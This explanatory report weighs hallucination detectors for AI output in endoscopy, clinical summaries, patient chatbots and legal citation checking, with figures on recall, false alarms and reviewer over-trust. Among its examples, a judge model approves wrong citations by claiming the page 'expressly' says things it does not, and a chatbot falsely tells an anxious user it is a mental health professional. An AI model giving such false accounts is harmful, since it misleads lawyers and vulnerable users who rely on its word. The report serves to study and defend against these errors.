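*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* tested nine detectors on 366 images from inside the digestive tract. Five models answered 12 questions about each image, for a total of 4,392 questions. A missed hallucination could leave a polyp untreated, while a false alarm means a clinician has to look at the image again. The table shows four of the detectors.

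| Detector | Signal | Average AUROC | Range across models |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ReXTrust | Activations from the model's middle layer | 0.89 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Highest token entropy | Uncertainty at the least certain token | 0.66 | 0.55–0.81 |
| SelfCheck-NLI | Contradictions among ten sampled answers | 0.56 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings among ten sampled answers | 0.49 | 0.39–0.58 |

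ReXTrust, a probe trained on up to 2,400 labelled answers per model, ranked first for all five models, but the test may overstate its performance. A program called GREEN labelled the test answers by comparing them with expert references, and it also supplied ReXTrust's training labels. The probe may therefore have learned some of GREEN's mistakes along with the signs of real hallucinations.

The consistency detectors did badly partly because some models repeat their errors. Shown an image of the cecum, the first part of the large intestine, Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples, and SelfCheck-NLI gave the answer a risk of only 0.105. But just 20% of Lingshu-32B's hallucinations had agreement of 80% or more, so repetition doesn't explain the whole failure. Another possible cause is that its answers averaged three words, and an entailment model may compare such short fragments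 poorly.

The benchmark paper favors a threshold with 80% recall when a clinician reviews the flagged answers, on the grounds that a needless review is better than a missed hallucination. It predicts acceptable precision for ReXTrust at that threshold but gives no figure. If the scores for answers with and without hallucinations followed bell curves of equal width, the false-alarm rate would be between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. Precision would then be 82% to 96% on the benchmark, where 44% to 77% of answers contained a hallucination, but it would fall to between 10% and 28% if only 5% of answers did.

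A good detector can't make up for a model that hallucinates often. ReXTrust had its highest AUROC, 0.93, on MedGemma-4B, which hallucinated on 76.5% of the questions. At 80% recall, about 42% of that model's unflagged answers would still be wrong. Yet this pairing easily passes the benchmark's reference point for deployment, an AUROC of 0.75, which the benchmark describes as a heuristic that nobody has validated clinically.

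### Clinical notes and discharge summaries

Hallucinations can be much rarer in clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those could have affected the patient's diagnosis or care. At a prevalence of 1.47%, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 21%.

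Studies that use a detector to count hallucinations report much higher rates. *CuraView* (2026) applied its detector to discharge summaries that Meditron-7B, a medical model, wrote for 25 patients. The detector flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) and classified 38 of the 45 as invented facts. No physician checked the flags, so the true rate could be much lower. *CuraView* calls the figure a screening estimate.

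An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a commercial assistant that summarizes patient records at seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers built a detector that splits each summary into single facts and checks them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries. This flag rate, reported in the headline as the hallucination rate, equals the actual rate only if the detector has as many false alarms as misses.

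The detector disagreed with physicians on about nine of 295 facts from five summaries. The true hallucination rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, and nearer 15% if all nine were misses. Five summaries are too few to rule out a larger error.

The assistant also drew on an average of only 5.8% of a patient's notes. A detector that checks the facts in a summary can't reveal what the summary leaves out. A consistency detector wouldn't work well here either, because two summaries can select different facts without either being false. When the assistant summarized the same record twice, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

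The flag rate corresponds to about seven flags per summary. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians spent 1,618 hours comparing 13,290 statements with patients' records. Three clinicians labelled each statement, so one check took about 2.4 minutes. At that pace, checking seven flags would take about 17 minutes. In a study that *Artificial Authority* describes, physicians needed only about ten minutes to grade a whole summary, although grading is a less thorough check. A hospital that sends every flag to a doctor could therefore lose the time the summaries were meant to save.

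VeriFact is a faithfulness detector for summaries of patient records. It splits a summary into statements, searches the patient's record for related facts, and uses Llama 3.1 70B to classify each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. In one example, a summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but the nurses had recorded that it was for a procedure. VeriFact marked the statement as not supported.

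VeriFact matched the clinicians' final verdicts on up to 92.7% of statements, while clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. These two figures aren't comparable, although Chung and colleagues take them as a sign that VeriFact is better at the task than the average clinician. If two clinicians each answered a yes-or-no question correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, they would agree with each other only about 88.5% of the time, even though each would be more accurate than VeriFact.

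When most statements are supported, overall agreement, like accuracy, can be high even for a program that approves everything. VeriFact approved 27 of the 30 statements in the paper's example summary, so such a program would agree with it 90% of the time. An operator needs to know recall and the false-alarm rate separately.

Precision and recall are hard to measure because clinicians often disagree about which statements lack support. On statements that at least one clinician marked "not supported", average agreement was only 31% to 34%. When experts disagree this much on the labels, a small difference in recall between two detectors means little. A developer could test detectors separately on the statements where all the clinicians agreed.

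Some disagreements come from gaps in the record. The records in this study contained notes from intensive care but not from other wards. A doctor writing a summary could use information from those other wards, and a detector would then flag true statements as unsupported. Clinicians agreed on only 73% of the statements from human-written summaries, compared with 88.5% of those from model-written summaries.

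Medical reasoning can cause false alarms too. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) criticizes studies that treat every inference as a fabrication. If a patient describes burning pain after meals and the note records suspected reflux, a strict detector may flag the diagnosis because the patient never said the word. Raising the threshold would remove this false alarm but might also let through an invented diagnosis. Showing inferences to the clinician as a separate category would be better.

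Evidence on LLM judges is mixed. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared six models with radiologists and found consistency scores of only 0.37 to 0.55 for hallucinations. The judges missed real hallucinations and reported some that didn't exist. More detailed instructions helped three of the models and made the other three worse.

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports much better results on real exchanges between surgical patients and an AI system. Its judge agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). The judge and the physicians used the same four clearly defined categories, which probably helped.

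### Medical advice and drug safety

Without local knowledge, a judge checking medical advice for hallucinations could miss errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 responses to clinicians in African primary care and found hallucinated content in 50 of them (3.4%). One response called a blood oxygen level of 95% abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Another misread "FGC" ("fair general condition") as female genital circumcision.

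A detector for patients' questions would also raise many false alarms if few answers contained hallucinations. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a safety system for medical chatbots, uses a model to rate each answer's risk from 1 to 5. On 200 examples from MedHallu, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with false ones, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.77. If the ratings for correct and false answers followed bell curves of equal width, 80% recall would mean a false-alarm rate of about 42%. If 3.4% of answers contained a hallucination, only about 6% of flags would then be correct. The detector was also less sensitive to plausible errors, which patients are least likely to notice.

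*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) is one of the few medical studies to report precision at a fixed recall. Its detectors, which read individual neurons, had a precision of about 74% at 90% recall for two medical models, but this precision is hard to interpret without the prevalence of hallucinations. The detectors also transferred poorly. For one of the models, PMC-LLaMA-7B, a detector scored 0.78 on the question set it was trained on but only 0.51 to 0.56 on three others.

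Combining a judge with other signals can help in sensitive conversations. In an example from *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a chatbot told an anxious user that it was a mental health professional with experience of many similar cases. A judge gave the reply a low risk score, but a model that combined the judge's score with features chosen with experts' help rated it as certain to be a hallucination. The combined model got another example wrong because of cautious wording and a low score from the judge. A simple rule that blocks any claim to professional credentials would be more dependable for the first error than either the judge or the combined model.

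Drug-safety staff collect reports of harm from medicines, and naming the wrong drug or omitting a reaction could hide a danger to other patients. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) argues that some errors should be treated as "never events", which a safety system must always prevent. A detector that relies on a threshold can guarantee this only if it flags everything.

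Preventing an error entirely is more realistic when a program can check for it exactly. For example, a program can compare every drug name in the output with the names in the original report and block any that don't appear there. It would need a list of brand names and synonyms to avoid false alarms. It also wouldn't detect a reaction linked to the wrong drug if both drugs were in the report, so a person would still have to check for that.

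### Invented legal citations

A false citation can lead to sanctions for the lawyer and a worse outcome for the client, and it wastes the court's and the other side's time. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. A false alarm usually takes a few minutes to check, but checking can be expensive if the case is available only from a commercial database, since some charge up to $100 per query.

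Looking up a cited case needs no threshold. If the case's name and citation match a reliable record, the case exists, however high the model's uncertainty was when it wrote the citation. An uncertainty score only estimates the risk that the case is invented, so it can be low for an invented case that the model repeats confidently and high for a real but obscure one.

Models remember citations too poorly to replace a lookup. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) tested 21 models on supplying or completing citations without any sources, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100. A model judging citations from memory would therefore have little basis for accepting or rejecting them.

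The lookup has to check the case name as well as the citation number. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model attached the citation "995 F.2d 348" to the wrong case. The citation is real but belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a program that checked only the number would approve it.

A real case can fail a lookup because free databases are incomplete. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, 132 correct citations were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinations. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often looked for the case elsewhere. When a lookup fails, a system should mark the citation as "not found" and pass it to someone with access to a fuller database.

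Liu and colleagues tested agents that could search for and read cases. The researchers inserted errors into excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed before 2022 and added some false case descriptions written by language models. About a quarter of the citations were wrong. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates that assume the test excerpts had the same mix and that each flag concerned one citation. The final column uses a prevalence of 6.6%, the rate at which GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched citations in another of the researchers' experiments.

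| System | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 6.6% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 37% | 58% | 32% | 11% |
| GPT-5 agent | 41% | 84% | 40% | 13% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76% | 63% | 6% | 41% |

A law firm may be better off with the GPT-5 agent, even though Claude Code has the higher F1. At 6.6% prevalence, the GPT-5 agent would raise about 22 extra false alarms for each additional error it caught, so it is the better choice if a missed error does more than 22 times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems likely for a court filing, where a missed error can bring sanctions and a false alarm takes minutes to resolve. For an internal research memo, the firm might prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer false alarms.

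Some of the GPT-5 agent's errors are fixable. It reached its 30-step limit in 29.5% of the tests, often after repeating the same search, and running out of steps caused 37% of the misses that Liu and colleagues analyzed. The agent also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, so a few of its apparent false alarms were correct.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

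Checking that a cited case exists can't reveal whether a lawyer has cited it for something it doesn't establish. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models could detect this error. The models received a passage from a court opinion or legal brief and the text of the cited source, and had to decide whether the source supported the claim. Verma created errors by replacing the cited case or changing only the page number.

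All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37% to 61% of errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models often accepted a page because it covered the same topic as the claim. In one example, a quotation about interpreting statements in context was cited to a page about competition between casinos, and GPT-5 approved it with a paraphrase it had made up.

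A stricter prompt, which told the models to look for quoted words and check the specific page, raised both recall and false alarms. The table shows four models' results on court opinions with the wrong page.

| Model | Recall, basic prompt | False-alarm rate | Recall, strict prompt | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
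| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more skeptical but not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-alarm rate rose more than its recall, but not Claude Opus 4.6, whose recall rose 15 points while its false-alarm rate rose one point. A firm should therefore test a prompt on the model it plans to use.

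Suppose a document contains 40 citations and two of them point to the wrong page. With the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about one of the two and raise two false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash would usually catch one or both, but it would also flag about 14 correct citations, so a lawyer might as well check all 40.

Exact text search could catch many of these errors without a judge. In 92% of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed and that contained a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. The judge could then assess only the claims without quotations. The search would have to allow for brackets, omissions and scanning errors, which also occur in correct quotations.

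True recall may be somewhat higher than these figures. Legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some altered citations may still support the claim. The errors that language models actually make may also differ from changed page numbers.

Detectors used on legal chatbots raise another kind of false alarm. *HalluDetect* (2025) compared its detector with two general faithfulness detectors on chatbot conversations. The general detectors caught 97% to 98% of hallucinations, but only 28% to 31% of their flags were correct. They often flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, such as a comment that a doctor should have prescribed the right medicine. HalluDetect filters these out before checking for hallucinations. With GPT-4o-mini, its precision was 54% and its recall was 94%, so the filter removed most of the false alarms and lowered recall only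 slightly.

### What professional guidance requires

The Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales expanded its supervision guidance in June 2026 to cover AI. According to the guidance, *Effective supervision*, work produced with AI needs "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorized individual, such as a solicitor, remains responsible for the service.

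The guidance lets firms match the amount of checking to the risk. For high-risk work, a supervisor might need to know about every file, while a small sample may be enough for routine work. The sample should include work that the employee did not ask the supervisor to look at. This advice is about supervising people, but it is also a good reason to sample answers that a detector did not flag, because a reviewer who sees only flagged answers can't discover what the detector misses.

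The rules for court documents are stricter. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from August, tells solicitors to make sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and that it advances their argument. Relying on an AI tool is not a suitable defense. The notice mentions a case in which a solicitor and a barrister faced a wasted costs application and a referral to their regulators. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal.

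Neither SRA document sets a numerical threshold for hallucination detectors, such as a minimum recall or maximum error rate. According to the notice, the SRA sets standards but doesn't prescribe how firms must meet them. The standard for court filings leaves little room for a threshold because it applies to every citation. A detector can help a lawyer decide which citations to check first, but it can't justify skipping the rest.

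The SRA's position doesn't show whether medical regulators or technical standards bodies set a numerical cut-off. The only numerical cut-off for a detector in the medical studies described here is the endoscopy benchmark's AUROC of 0.75, which does not specify an operating point.

### How people respond to flags

A detector's recall overstates its benefit if reviewers ignore correct flags or stop checking everything else. If the detector has a recall of r, reviewers act on a share h of its correct flags, and they find a share u of the hallucinations it missed, the share they catch in total is

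total caught = r × h + (1 − r) × u

The GPT-5 agent in Liu and colleagues' study caught 53% of wrong page references. Suppose a lawyer who checks every citation without a detector finds 60% of such errors. If the lawyer uses the agent, acts on 95% of its correct flags and still finds 60% of the errors it missed, the total rises to 78%. If the lawyer trusts unflagged citations and finds only 10% of the missed errors, the total is 55%, lower than without a detector.

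A pilot at NYU Langone Health suggests that this kind of over-trust is a risk. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a test of AI-written summaries on 100 general medicine admissions. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written drafts, yet senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts. The junior doctors may have trusted the polished text too much, or they may have made fewer edits because it needed less rewording. The pilot did not include a detector, so it can't show how much an unflagged answer would increase their trust.

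Yesil Science reports a survey in which 98% of clinicians found the records assistant easy to use, but only 46% felt comfortable relying on its output with little checking. Those who do feel comfortable are the most likely to miss an unflagged error.

An LLM judge's explanation could make over-trust worse. Verma examined errors that GPT-5 had approved and found that about two thirds of its explanations described the page as "expressly" or "explicitly" containing supporting text that wasn't there. A busy lawyer might accept such an explanation without opening the case. The system should show reviewers the source passage and require the judge to point to exact words in it.

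Too many false alarms cause the opposite problem, alert fatigue, in which people dismiss correct warnings along with false ones. If the lawyer in the example dismissed half of the correct flags but still checked everything else, the total would again be only 55%. Alert fatigue is a familiar problem with drug-interaction warnings in prescribing software. But those warnings follow fixed rules and appear while a doctor is ordering a drug, so doctors' override rates may not apply to hallucination flags on a finished summary.

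Operators should therefore measure how their own reviewers respond to flags. They can insert a few known errors into a test queue and measure the share that reviewers catch with a flag (h) and without one (u). These rates show whether a stricter or looser threshold would catch more errors in total.

### A suitable rule for each field

The evidence is thinner outside medicine and law. The real peer reviews that Lin and colleagues tested contained only 20 hallucinations, and the GridAnchor tests used a simulated electricity grid. The rules in the table are practical recommendations based on these studies and the consequences of errors, since no study has compared the rules directly.

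| Field | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Suitable rule | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Missed or mistaken treatment | Another look at the image | Use a probe to set priorities, but have a clinician check every answer that affects treatment | Moderate for ranking detectors, weak for any threshold |
| Clinical notes and discharge summaries | A false history that later doctors rely on | A few minutes with the record | Check each statement against the record and show inferences separately | Moderate: real records, but clinicians disagree about the labels |
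| Drug doses and drug-safety reports | Injury, or a danger that goes unnoticed | A short check | Match names and numbers exactly, then have a person check every dose | Weak: few tests of detectors |
| Advice to patients | Harm to someone who can't spot the error | Delayed or withheld advice | Use a low threshold and send flagged answers to a clinician | Weak: small tests with prepared errors |
| Whether a cited case exists | Sanctions and wasted hearings | Minutes, or a paid search | Look up every citation and treat "not found" as unresolved | Strong for matched cases, limited by gaps in free databases |
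| Whether a cited case supports the claim | A misstatement of the law | Reading the cited page | Search for quotations, use a judge to set priorities, and have a lawyer read every cited page before filing | Moderate: large tests, but mostly artificial errors |
| Peer review | An unfair decision on a paper | An editor's time | Use a strong judge and have an editor check its flags | Weak: 20 real hallucinations |
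| Electricity grids | A wrong command | A delayed command | Set a separate false-alarm limit for each type of claim | Weak: simulation only |
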